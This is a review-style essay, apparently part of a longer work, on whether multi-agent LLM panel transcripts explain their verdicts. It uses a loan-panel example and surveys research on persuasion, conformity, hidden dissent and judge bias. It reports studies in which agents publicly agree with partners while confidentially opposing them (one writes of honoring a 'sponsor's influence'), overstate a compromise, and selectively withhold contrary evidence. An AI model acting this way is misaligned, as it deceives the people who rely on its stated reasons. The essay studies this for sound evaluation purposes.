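For the loan panel, restoring A's activations could confirm that B's message changed A's answer, but not whether the word "refuse" or the point about the collateral did so. To separate the effect of the suggested answer from that of the facts and reasoning, Meng and colleagues edited the message, as Batra and colleagues had done. On the artificial task, Gemma 3 4B was right 89.7 per cent of the time with the original message, 90.1 per cent with only its facts and reasoning, and 52.2 per cent with only its suggested answer.

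### Persuasive arguments and sound ones

These edits are good evidence that the log is more than decoration. B's paragraph may well have changed A's mind, even if A settled on its new answer before writing anything about the collateral. A reader who wants to rely on the verdict also needs to know whether A would have resisted a bad paragraph.

Hao and colleagues tested this by having a single peer support a wrong answer in four ways. They told each agent that it had previously given the correct answer, which was true in 253 of the 500 cases. (As in choice-blindness experiments, the rest received a false account of their own choice.)

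| Wrong answers adopted (%) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer's choice alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Choice with a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Choice with general text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Choice with a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Hao and colleagues drew these cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of being misled, so the rates are much higher than in an ordinary debate. The differences between rows are more useful than the rates themselves. A specific wrong argument persuaded all three models more often than a bare claim did. Empty text that looked like reasoning persuaded GPT-4o but made DeepSeek more resistant, so DeepSeek was evidently responding to more than the presence of an explanation. The wrong arguments were also about 100 tokens longer than the empty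 text, which may account for some of their advantage.

In the ordinary debates, agents were somewhat more likely to adopt right answers than wrong ones. Hao and colleagues compared agents that started out wrong and had at least one correct peer with agents that started out right, adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' choices, those that started out wrong adopted correct answers 8.8 percentage points more often than those that started out right adopted wrong ones. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, both groups switched more often, but the gap was similar, at 8.3 points. The reasoning made agents more likely to switch but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even the gap may exist partly because agents hold wrong answers less firmly.

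The final majority votes were right on 77.35 per cent of all questions, whether the agents had read one another's reasoning or had only reconsidered. The two conditions gave different verdicts on at least 214 questions, with each right on 107 that the other got wrong.

*When Debate Helps* formally models when persuasion improves accuracy. It extends the counting model by letting an argument add weight beyond its one vote. The added weight raises an agent's belief in the correct answer only if that answer's share of the weight is larger than the probability the agent already gives it. For example, if an agent gives the correct answer a probability of 60 per cent, more than 60 per cent of the added weight must go to that answer. On average, an agent learns nothing from forceful arguments that are no better than its current opinion.

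Agents may also count the same argument more than once. Meng and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B up to seven messages supporting one answer, which were identical copies, paraphrases or different pieces of evidence. When the agent had started with the wrong answer and the messages supported the right one, seven messages of any kind corrected more than 99 per cent of the errors. When it had started with the right answer and the messages supported a wrong one, seven copies misled it in 6.3 per cent of cases, seven paraphrases in 73.2 per cent, and seven different pieces of evidence in 95.1 per cent. The paraphrases had most of the effect of different evidence, although they contained nothing new. If C restates B's point about the collateral in its own words, A may treat one valuation as two.

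## Do agents say in the discussion what they answer in private?

Most experiments on influence between agents count an agent as influenced when its stated answer changes. But an agent that switches to "refuse" after reading B's message may now agree with B or may only have stopped objecting.

### Compliance and acceptance

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, when people only say what the group says, from private acceptance, when they also come to believe it. The distinction goes back to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which a participant sat in a group and said aloud which of several lines matched another in length. Everyone else in the group was working for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. On those rounds, participants gave the same answer about a third of the time. Afterwards some said they had seen the right answer but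 hadn't wanted to stand out, while others had come to think the group must be right. Participants who could write their answers privately went along much less often.

A researcher can send a language model two copies of the same prompt, one asking for an answer that the other agents will read and the other adding that nobody on the panel will see the reply. The private answer never enters the discussion, so asking for it doesn't affect what happens next. The two answers will sometimes differ by chance, so a study needs a comparison condition to show how often this happens.

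### When agreement is useful

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had two copies of a model discuss whether to promote an employee, submit a scientific manuscript or endorse a climate bill. Their roles gave them reasons to disagree but did not instruct them to persuade each other or reach agreement. In each of five rounds, each agent gave a confidential stance and a public one in separate calls, and only the public one entered the conversation.

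In some of the 750 runs, which used ten models, the researchers added a fact that made agreement useful to one of the agents, such as a past favour from its partner or the prospect of depending on that partner later. In other runs they added a fact that supported the agent's own position, or added nothing. That agent's public and confidential stances differed on 2.8 per cent of turns when the researchers added nothing, 0.5 per cent when the added fact supported its position, and 39.9 per cent when agreement was useful. The promise of confidentiality was the same throughout, so it can't have produced the gap by itself.

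In one promotion case, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opposed the candidate in the first round. It publicly supported promotion from the second round on, but its confidential stance remained "do not promote". In the last round, it wrote confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

The models differed widely, and the size of the gap between an agent's public and private stances means little unless both stances are shown. These are the results for five models when the agent expected to depend on its partner later.

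| Share of turns (%) | Public stance agreed with partner | Confidential stance agreed with partner | The two stances differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3 | 6.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7 | 26.7 | 21.3 |

When no fact was added, none of the five agreed with its partner on more than 12 per cent of turns, publicly or confidentially. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest example of compliance. GPT-5.4 agreed confidentially on a third of turns, so the pressure affected more than its public statements. Flash-Lite agreed with its partner on a third of turns both publicly and confidentially, which is what private acceptance would look like, so its zero is not evidence of independence.

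DeepSeek mostly differed in the opposite direction. Its figures imply that on 14 of the 16 turns where its public and private stances differed, it opposed its partner in public but agreed in private. The average of 39.9 per cent therefore includes some hidden agreement as well as hidden dissent.

The agents also filled in a 15-item questionnaire in both channels, and their answers differed much less than their stances did. When agreement was useful, the public and confidential answers fell on opposite sides of neutral for 6.6 per cent of items, compared with 2.6 per cent when no fact was added. One run suggests why the stances could differ so much more. A DeepSeek agent noted in both channels that the climate bill had no means of enforcement. It endorsed the bill in public anyway, to keep the coalition together and press for enforcement later, but treated the same weakness as decisive in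 confidence.

An assigned role can lead an agent to say something different in discussion than in private, even without added pressure. A Claude Opus 4.6 agent assigned to promote the climate bill admitted privately that its proposed compromise was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly". The skeptic on the loan panel might admit the same about its objection to the collateral.

However, these agents were playing roles. When a committee member admits in a confidential note to pleasing a sponsor, the model may just be writing what fits the scene. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues therefore treat the confidential channel as a second kind of output and don't claim that it reveals beliefs.

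### Comments that hint at a consensus

People sometimes go along with a group because they misjudge what its members think. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine models, using 480 scenarios from fields such as hiring and financial compliance. Four copies of a model first decided separately whether to proceed, block the case or send it for further review. Each copy then read comments that hinted at a particular wrong decision without stating a vote, decided again, and estimated what the other copies had privately decided. In a separate condition, each copy also saw the others' real first decisions.

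In one scenario, a bank is considering a $5 million transfer for a cryptocurrency business. The money passes through several new anonymous wallets, and the client's explanation is vague. The right decision is to review the transfer further, but the comments lean towards approval. For example, one comment is that the client has supplied all the required paperwork.

| | Correct alone (%) | Correct after the comments (%) | Correct after seeing others' first decisions (%) | Misjudged the others' majority (%) |
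|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | 61.2 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.1 | 42.1 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 55.6 |

All nine models became less accurate after the comments, by between 12.7 and 47.8 percentage points. In 47.3 per cent of scenarios, the number of correct copies of Qwen2.5-7B fell from at least three to at most one. The model's accuracy was 72.8 per cent when the comments were neutral, so the hints caused most of the drop.

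The comments were scripted, though, not written by the agents. They carried no information about what the other copies had decided, and an agent that believed them would usually misjudge its peers. The answer format also labelled the second decision "public", but the prompt did not say that anyone would read it. The experiment therefore compares the agents' answers before and after they read some comments, and the agents may have sincerely changed their minds.

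False beliefs about the group don't explain the differences between models either. Qwen2.5-7B misjudged its peers least often but lost the most accuracy, while Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged its peers most often and lost only 16.4 points.

An agent could also recover simply by adopting the other copies' first decisions, which were usually right. When the researchers told agents that a majority supported the wrong decision, Qwen2.5-7B chose it 61.0 per cent of the time, so it seems to follow whatever majority it sees. Llama became even less accurate when it saw the real decisions, as Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge.

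YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, reports that agents across eight models publicly went along with a norm they privately opposed 64 to 94 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because YS assigned the private opinions in the prompt and told the dissenting agents to fit in. Without that instruction or a hint that others supported the norm, the rates were still 52 to 92 per cent. But YS scored the statements by counting keywords and treated neutral ones as conformity.

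### A threshold for withheld dissent

A group can recover from a mistake only if someone who knows better speaks up. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much silence a group can tolerate. In its model, an agent whose private answer differs from the majority it sees states the majority's answer (withholding) with probability c. An agent that withholds then adopts the majority's answer in private (internalisation) with probability a. If the agent states its own answer instead, the visible disagreement may lead agents to reconsider.

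Reconsidering can turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The difference between the two rates is the net correction rate:

γ = ρ(2r − 1)

Here ρ is how readily agents reconsider when they see disagreement, and r is the chance that they then choose the right answer. If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.8, then γ is 0.3. If r is 0.5, agents that reconsider are only guessing, and γ is 0.

Now take a large group in which nearly everyone is wrong. The few correct agents always face a wrong majority. In each round a fraction c × a of them conform and then adopt the wrong answer. The fraction 1 − c that speak up produce a net gain at the rate γ. The correct minority grows if the gain exceeds the loss:

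(1 − c)γ > ca

Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.3 and a = 0.5, c* is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. If agents withhold 20 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the correct answer spreads. If they withhold 60 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.12 and the loss is 0.30, so the correct answer dies out.

Internalisation matters as much as silence. If a falls to 0.1, the group can tolerate agents withholding their answers up to 75 per cent of the time. If a is zero, c* is 1, because agents that conform in public still hold the right answer and may state it in a later round. The formula assumes that each agent sees at least three others, so it doesn't apply directly to the loan panel, where each agent sees two.

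To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for a private answer in every round. They counted a round as withholding if the agent's previous private answer had opposed the majority and its new public answer matched it. This includes agents persuaded by new evidence. They also counted the round as internalisation if the agent's private answer changed in that round. The dissent that stays hidden is c × (1 − a). With c at 0.4 and a at 0.9, agents would "withhold" at 40 per cent of their opportunities to dissent but privately disagree with their public answer at only 4 per cent. Much of what the paper's title calls withheld dissent could be ordinary persuasion.

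The result also depends on how the researchers ask for the private answer. They used a separate call because they expected a model that had just given a public answer to make its private answer match. When they instead asked for both answers in one reply, with the private one first, more agents kept their old private answer. Rounds that had counted as internalisation, where the agent seems persuaded, now counted only as withholding, where it seems merely to comply in public.

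### Groups whose members hold different facts

Mansuri and colleagues tested their model on hidden-profile tasks, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In these tasks, the facts every member knows point to the wrong choice, so the group has to pool the facts only some members know to find the right one.

In the version for AI agents, five panelists compare two job candidates by counting favourable findings. A briefing that everyone reads contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical panelist also has private notes with one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. That panelist counts four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, and so prefers the weaker one. If all five hold such notes and share them, the count is eight for the weaker candidate and eleven for the stronger.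 In some tasks, up to three panelists have enough private findings to reach the right answer alone.

The panelists answered independently and then discussed the case for three rounds. In each round they could publish a recommendation and disclose one private finding, but could not argue in free text. Some panels were told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, some had no such instruction, and some were told that the team valued agreement and that their evaluation depended partly on cohesion.

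Across nine models, agents withheld more often as the pressure to conform increased. The gain from discussion over a vote on the first answers shrank as the withholding rate rose relative to c*. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. On the third, whose questions need facts from several documents, the relation was unclear. The estimated c* there was always zero, yet discussion still produced small gains.

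Models that reason before answering withheld less but stayed above their own critical rate under all three instructions, because they internalised more. Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five models and set a sixth to its lowest reasoning level. All six then gained more from discussion. Their internalisation rates fell or stayed about the same, and their withholding rates showed no consistent change. With reasoning off, agents more often kept a correct minority answer in private, and so could still correct the group later.

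Reasoning models also tended to disclose findings that supported their own answer and withhold findings against it. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model without this kind of reasoning, shared the decisive evidence more often but used it less well. An agent's public and private answers can therefore match even when the log is missing the facts that would have changed both.

To test whether public answers affect the gain from discussion, the researchers changed the public answers of four models. When they replaced every public answer with the majority answer the agent saw, the gain almost disappeared. When they published each agent's private answer instead, only GPT-4o-mini gained more. The other three already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private, so there was little private disagreement to reveal.

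The threshold model uses only the answer in each message, not the evidence, so it predicted too few recoveries from a wrong first vote. Those recoveries happened when agents disclosed decisive private findings, and the log may well then contain what changed the verdict. The net correction rate is also a poor measure of the effect of dissent, because in most settings agents did not reconsider in proportion to the disagreement they saw.

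### Reading a premise that nobody stated

*Silent Dissent* examines the agent's activations instead of asking for a private answer. Its questions require an intermediate fact. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, the agent has to work out that the country is Spain, but neither the question nor the answer, "Madrid", mentions Spain. The agent answers alone, reads three scripted peers who all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and then answers again.

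Just before this second answer, the researchers applied the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations into the words a model is close to producing. They checked whether the unstated premise, here "Spain", ranked among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They then subtracted the share of cases in which an unrelated place ranked that high from the share in which the premise did. They also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it.

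| | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer visible: agents that gave in (%) | 8 | 25 | 39 | 90 |
| Excess hits for the original premise among them (points) | 85 | 24 | 22 | 3 |
| First answer hidden: agents that gave in (%) | 89 | 36 | 73 | 71 |
| Excess hits for the original premise among them (points) | 43 | 37 | 29 | 25 |

In three of the four models, a substantial trace of the original premise remained when the agent was about to state the majority's answer. When the agent's first answer was hidden, a substantial trace remained in all four. Hiding that answer also made Qwen3.5-4B switch to the majority's answer eleven times as often, which fits the evidence that models favour answers they take to be their own.

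A trace of the premise may not show that an agent still judges its earlier answer correct. In the hidden-answer test, the models could not have copied the premise from their earlier reply, so they must have been able to work it out again from the question. An agent may compute "Spain" whenever it reads about the Sagrada Familia, whether or not it still judges "Madrid" correct. Agents that gave in to the majority also showed traces of the premise behind the majority's answer. Nearly all the evidence comes from questions about people's birthplaces and universities. In three of the models, no agent gave in on questions about capitals, such as the Spanish example.

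The researchers strengthened the old premise's pattern in the activations to test whether agents could still use it. At the most effective setting, the original answer became the most likely in 41 per cent of tests on Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent on Qwen3.6-27B. Strengthening an unrelated place did this in 8 and 9 per cent, respectively. The result for the larger model is uncertain, and the intervention had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

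When the researchers required the premise to rank in the top 10 instead of the top 100, the excess fell to 12 points for Qwen3.5-4B and disappeared for the other three models. In an earlier experiment, they ordered agents to report a particular multiple-choice letter whatever they thought, and tried to read the letter each agent had originally chosen. The method ranked the agent's original letter first in none of 1,000 cases.

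Orders of this kind also nearly erased the premise in three models, so its absence doesn't show that an agent has been persuaded. In debates without scripted peers, in the first round after the agents read one another, a vote based on the answers that the activations favoured was no more accurate than a vote based on the stated answers.

### What the vote counts

None of these methods reveals what an agent believes, if it believes anything. A promise of confidentiality is part of the prompt, and a model may respond to it as it would to any other instruction. Mansuri and colleagues also found that weaker models changed their private answers even in rounds with no disagreement and no new evidence. A gap between an agent's public and private answers is evidence that the audience affected what it said.

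The verdict depends only on the answers that the aggregation rule counts. Suppose A and B publicly say "refuse" and C says "approve", but A would answer "approve" in private. The panel refuses the loan two to one. The log correctly records the immediate cause of the refusal, because A's private answer never entered the vote. But a reader who takes the log as a record of the agents' judgments will think two of them found the application too weak, when only one would say so in private.

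## Does the verdict follow from the reasons the agents gave?

Even if every agent votes as it privately judges and states exactly the reasons that produced its vote, the verdict can still fail to follow from the panel's reasons taken together.

### A refusal that no majority can explain

The lender's panel assesses a second loan under the same rule, which allows approval only if the income is stable and the collateral is sufficient.

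| | Income stable? | Collateral sufficient? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| B | Yes | No | Refuse |
| C | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

All three agents apply the rule correctly. Two of them find the income stable and two find the collateral sufficient, so the loan qualifies on the panel's majority findings. Yet two of the three agents vote to refuse it. If the lender tells the applicant that the income was unstable or the collateral was weak, it gives a reason that most of the panel rejected.

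Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem for courts with several judges in *The One and the Many* (1993), and it later became known as the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, gives every member equal weight, and settles each statement in the same way, using only the votes on that statement.

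The lender can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these requirements. It could let the agents vote only on the two conditions and then apply the rule itself, in which case it would approve the loan. Or it could treat a condition as met only if all three agents accept it. It would then refuse the loan and could consistently explain that the panel had not established either condition, but one mistaken agent could block any application.

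The same three messages therefore lead to approval under one aggregation rule and refusal under another, so the rule helps cause the verdict even if no agent mentions it. For similar reasons, *DiscernBench* (2026), which tests agents in institutional settings, recommends that evaluators examine how a group passes on, suppresses or unequally weights its members' intermediate judgments, as well as its final answer.

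Such splits need not be rare. If each agent independently had a 70 per cent chance of finding each condition met, this split would occur in about 13 per cent of applications (6 × 0.49 × 0.21 × 0.21). Copies of one model would probably split this way less often, because they tend to make the same judgments.

### Agreement for different reasons

B and C both refuse the second loan, but for different reasons. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) looked for this kind of agreement in panels of three agents that answered medical questions, debated for one round and voted. In their example, three agents correctly recommend atropine, a drug for a slow heartbeat. One writes that it stimulates a receptor, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. Only the second explanation is correct.

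To measure how well the reasons match, Wang and Yang take the agents that voted for the winning answer and split each one's reasoning into steps. Two steps score −1 if a classifier judges that they contradict each other. Otherwise they get a score for similarity of meaning. Each step keeps its best score against any step in the other agent's reasoning, and for two agents A and B

alignment = ½ × (average best score of A's steps + average best score of B's steps)

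If A's steps average 0.8 and B's average 0.7, their alignment is 0.75. The researchers average the alignment over all pairs of agreeing agents and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

Because each step keeps only its best score, the formula can miss contradictions. A step about the wrong receptor might contradict one step in a colleague's reasoning but still score well against another that merely mentions the slow heartbeat. The measure also correlated only weakly (0.26) with the ratings of three medically trained annotators.

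Debate made the reasons of agreeing agents slightly less similar. With Qwen2.5-72B on 499 MedThink-Bench questions, average similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.769, while the share of steps counted as contradicted fell from 14.4 to 5.4 per cent. On 500 four-option exam questions from MedQA, similarity fell only to 0.787. Accuracy barely changed on either set. Wang and Yang call this combination of fewer contradictions and less similar reasons a "consistency illusion".

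The drop in contradictions is doubtful because the measure leaves out questions on which no two agents agree. After debate, the share of such questions rose from 5.6 to 14.2 per cent on MedThink-Bench and from 0.4 to 15.2 per cent on MedQA. When Wang and Yang assumed the worst about the excluded questions, contradictions were more common after debate than among agents that had never debated. The finding of lower alignment still held in the same test.

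Openly incompatible reasons also seem to be rare. Wang and Yang classified the 50 least aligned cases in each set for which the panel's answer was right. Only 3 of these 100 cases involved contradictory facts. In 41 the agents gave different but compatible reasons, and in 26 an agent had adopted the majority's answer without giving reasoning. But loosely written messages may hide contradictions. When the researchers required agents to name the medical fact behind every claim, 27 of the 100 least aligned cases involved contradictory facts.

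Different reasons for the same verdict can also be a sign that it is well supported. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), five agents with different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, decided whether to remove 600 items from a hate-speech dataset. Human annotators had disagreed least about the 118 items on which the agents reached the same decision for dissimilar reasons. The average disagreement score for these was 0.35, compared with 0.64 where the agents agreed for similar reasons, although that second group had only 24 items. The 118 may have been clear cases, in which any set of priorities leads to the same decision. Even when a verdict is well supported in this way, a summary that cites a single reason will misdescribe most of the votes behind it.

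Comparing the agents' reasons might at least expose a panel that is unanimously wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this using eight answers to each medical question from one model, Qwen3-8B, before any discussion. All eight answers matched on 746 MedQA questions, and on 100 of those they were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

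The researchers expected the explanations for wrong answers to diverge, because there would be no real mechanism for all eight to cite, so they measured how far the explanations' concluding claims implied one another. Given one right and one wrong unanimous answer from MedQA, choosing by this measure would identify the right one 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The measure would probably work less well after a debate, because agents can then copy one another's reasons as well as their answers.

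Challenging the answer worked a little better. When Wang and colleagues gave the model documents that argued against its unanimous answers, it dropped 12.0 per cent of the wrong answers (about 12) and 3.6 per cent of the right ones (about 23). A dropped answer was therefore still more likely to be right than wrong, and the model kept 88 wrong answers.

### Facts that disappear during the discussion

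A panel can also reach its verdict while considering fewer facts than it had at the start. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 everyday moral disputes and 1,044 news issues. Their method, DelibTrace, breaks the background of each issue into short factual statements. GPT-5 then marks a fact as critical if omitting it could change how someone judges the issue. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and the agents discuss the issue for three rounds.

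Before the discussion, the agents' statements contained nearly all the critical facts. By the third round, between 22 and 72 per cent of these facts no longer appeared in any agent's message, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could read one another's messages. Reading those messages caused much of the loss. GPT-4.1 agents dropped 67.8 per cent of the critical facts about news issues in full discussion, but only 19.2 per cent when they wrote three rounds without interacting. The surviving facts tended to be more general than the lost ones.

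When Wan and colleagues told the agents to be stubborn, their positions stayed further apart, but the amount of information they retained changed only slightly. Agents that still disagree in the last round may therefore be relying on as little evidence as agents that quickly reach consensus.

A fact that an agent mentions in the first round but not in the third may have shaped the agent's view before it stopped mentioning the fact. Someone who reads the whole transcript can find that fact, unlike a judge that receives only the final statements. But that reader may also credit the verdict to a fact that the agents had stopped mentioning long before the vote.

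Wan and colleagues also tested whether discussion harms decisions. They chose moral disputes that a single model judged correctly when it had the full background, and panels got 19.2 per cent of these wrong. One possible cause is that agents dropped facts during the discussion. But if the agents started with partial facts and assigned positions, as in the main experiment, those conditions could have caused some of the mistakes even if no agent dropped a fact.

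Wan and colleagues then asked each model the same questions directly. The panel's final majority matched the direct answer in 59 to 76 per cent of cases, and they conclude that consensus stays anchored to the model's prior leaning. The figures support this only modestly, because unrelated yes-or-no answers would match half the time if yes and no were equally common, and more often if the same answer predominated in both sets.

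### The judge is another decision-maker

When a judge model delivers the verdict, it adds another decision between the agents' reasons and the outcome. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a version in which a new agent reads all the final answers and writes its own. Such a judge could refuse the second loan by counting the agents' votes, or approve it by counting their findings.

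*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models a judge that combines three things:

log odds of the verdict = log prior odds + evidence in the first answers + evidence in the debate

Suppose the answers and the debate together triple the odds of refusal. A judge with no initial preference then gives refusal a probability of 75 per cent. A judge that started at 20 per cent and read the same transcript reaches only 43 per cent and approves the loan.

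Some designers try to exclude the judge's own opinion. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes an adjudicator that holds no belief of its own and evaluates only the arguments. Instructing a model to set its opinion aside may not work, because it usually has a leaning before it reads the arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that a judge's prior beliefs play a significant role on subjective questions.

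In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) changed the judge's leaning and kept the debates the same. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about unfamiliar technologies. The instructions for the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave it either a true or a false general belief about the topic. One false belief was that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

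Judges whose instructions gave them a true belief were right 91 per cent of the time before the debate and 93 per cent after it. For judges given a false belief, accuracy fell from 13 per cent to 8 per cent. The two groups were therefore 85 percentage points apart after reading the same debates. This gap probably overstates the effect of an ordinary leaning, because a model may treat a belief in its instructions as an order.

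One-sided arguments moved these judges more than debates did. When a single adviser argued for one of the two statements, accuracy fell from 92 to 75 per cent among judges with a true belief and rose from 11 to 21 per cent among those with a false one. In a debate, the opposing arguments may largely cancel out, leaving the verdict to depend on the judge's leaning.

Other judges relied more on what they read. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when assigned a false belief, improved from 4 to 20 per cent after the debate. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Human judges improved from 41 to 58 per cent.

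Using several judges creates a second deliberation with the same problems as the first. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, judges in the minority changed their verdict 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for judges in the majority. In panels where two of the three judges had the true belief, the discussion lowered accuracy from 93 to 82 per cent.

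Removing part of the debate shows which messages the judge needs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Including the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. But the judge did just as well when the researchers removed the rebuttals and left only the opening statements. Someone reading the full transcript could easily credit the verdict to a rebuttal that the judge didn't need.

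In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. It was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so it had little to add. These judges also checked the solution less often when a critic was present and tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony.

AI judges can also respond to features unrelated to the merits. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave 20 model set-ups summaries of 15 real appeals on which the human judges had split, with an argument for each side. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up.

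Some of these changes of verdict may be due to chance. Suttle and Lillis also ran the cases repeatedly without arguments, and one set-up of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common verdict 92 per cent of the time. Two runs of a judge that consistent would differ in roughly 8 to 15 per cent of cases by chance, so the order may not have caused the 11 per cent of verdicts that changed when it was reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common verdict 97 per cent of the time but changed 18 per cent of its verdicts when the order was reversed, so the order probably affected it.

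In the same experiment, judges relied on both the arguments and their own views. When the most and least persuasive models wrote the opposing arguments, the more persuasive model won 63 to 90 per cent of the time, even though the party it represented was assigned at random. But in 40 to 93 per cent of the appeals, depending on the set-up, the judge significantly favoured one party across all the arguments it read.

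Order also affects how models weigh individual arguments. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) shuffled the arguments in debates without changing which ones supported or attacked which others, and Llama 3 70B generally became worse at ranking the arguments by strength.

A judge that steps in only to break ties has less control over the results. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of small models that debated questions about etiquette in 75 countries, with a larger model as judge only when the two still disagreed. The system matched the accuracy of the judge working alone in 2 of 21 pairings. The system therefore did not simply reproduce the judge's answers, but the judge alone was usually more accurate.

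The lender could test its own judge in a similar way, by asking it for a verdict on the file without the transcript, then with it, and then with the agents' messages in a different order.

### Is a good justification enough?

Perhaps the causes of a verdict matter little as long as the stated reasons are good. Courts work roughly this way. Suttle and Lillis quote a list of the rights that make up a fair hearing, which includes a reasoned decision that takes account of the evidence and addresses the parties' arguments, but not an account of the judge's mental processes. A losing party can appeal by showing an error of law or fact in the written opinion, and the appeal court need not know whether the judge had decided before writing it.

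This is a strong argument. As with the first loan, a valuation can settle whether weak collateral justified a refusal, whatever actually caused the refusal. A causal explanation is much harder to contest, because an applicant can't inspect a model's activations or pay for hundreds of replays. And if the agents relied on a valuation that was wrong, the refusal is still wrong, even if they reported their reasons sincerely.

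A court's written opinion helps people predict later decisions, because lawyers expect courts to follow the reasons they publish. A panel of language models reviewing loan applications doesn't see its earlier reasons unless the lender includes them in its instructions. If the agents give way to any confident objection, an applicant who offers better collateral because of an earlier log may still be rejected. People can use the stated reasons to predict the next verdict only if those reasons describe what determines the agents' decisions, or if something makes the agents follow them.

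Good reasons are also weaker evidence of what decided a close case. The appeals in Suttle and Lillis's experiment had divided experienced judges, so a competent opinion could be written for either side. If reversing the order of the parties changes the winner, both rulings may come with respectable reasons, and checking those reasons would not reveal that the losing party lost because of its place in the prompt. In the discursive dilemma, the majority that refused the loan has no shared reason for the applicant to check.

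Reasons that are correct in every case can also hide bias. Suppose the lender receives 100 applications with weak collateral from each of two districts, and the panel refuses 90 from one district and 60 from the other. The rule against weak collateral justifies every refusal, so an auditor who checks the reasons for the refusals will find nothing wrong. The favouritism lies in the weak applications the panel approved. Comparing verdicts between the districts would reveal the difference, and replaying the same files with the district changed would show whether the district caused it.

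Even in law, the stated reasons don't always settle whether a decision stands. A judge with a financial stake in a case has to step aside, however good an opinion they might write. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a worker can answer an employer's legitimate reason by showing that it was a pretext for discrimination. One way is to show that the employer overlooked the same conduct in workers of another race. An applicant whose collateral really was weak could raise the same objection if the panel had approved others with equally weak collateral.

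## Can a system be built so that its transcript explains the verdict?

When the loan panel votes, a program counts the agents' answers and ignores their reasons. The lender could instead ask the agents only for arguments and have the program calculate the verdict from them by a fixed rule. Anyone with the record could then repeat the calculation, change an argument and see exactly what difference it makes. Somov and colleagues made this work on a small scale by having a software tool apply a fixed rule to a model's checklist.

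### Arguments as nodes in a graph

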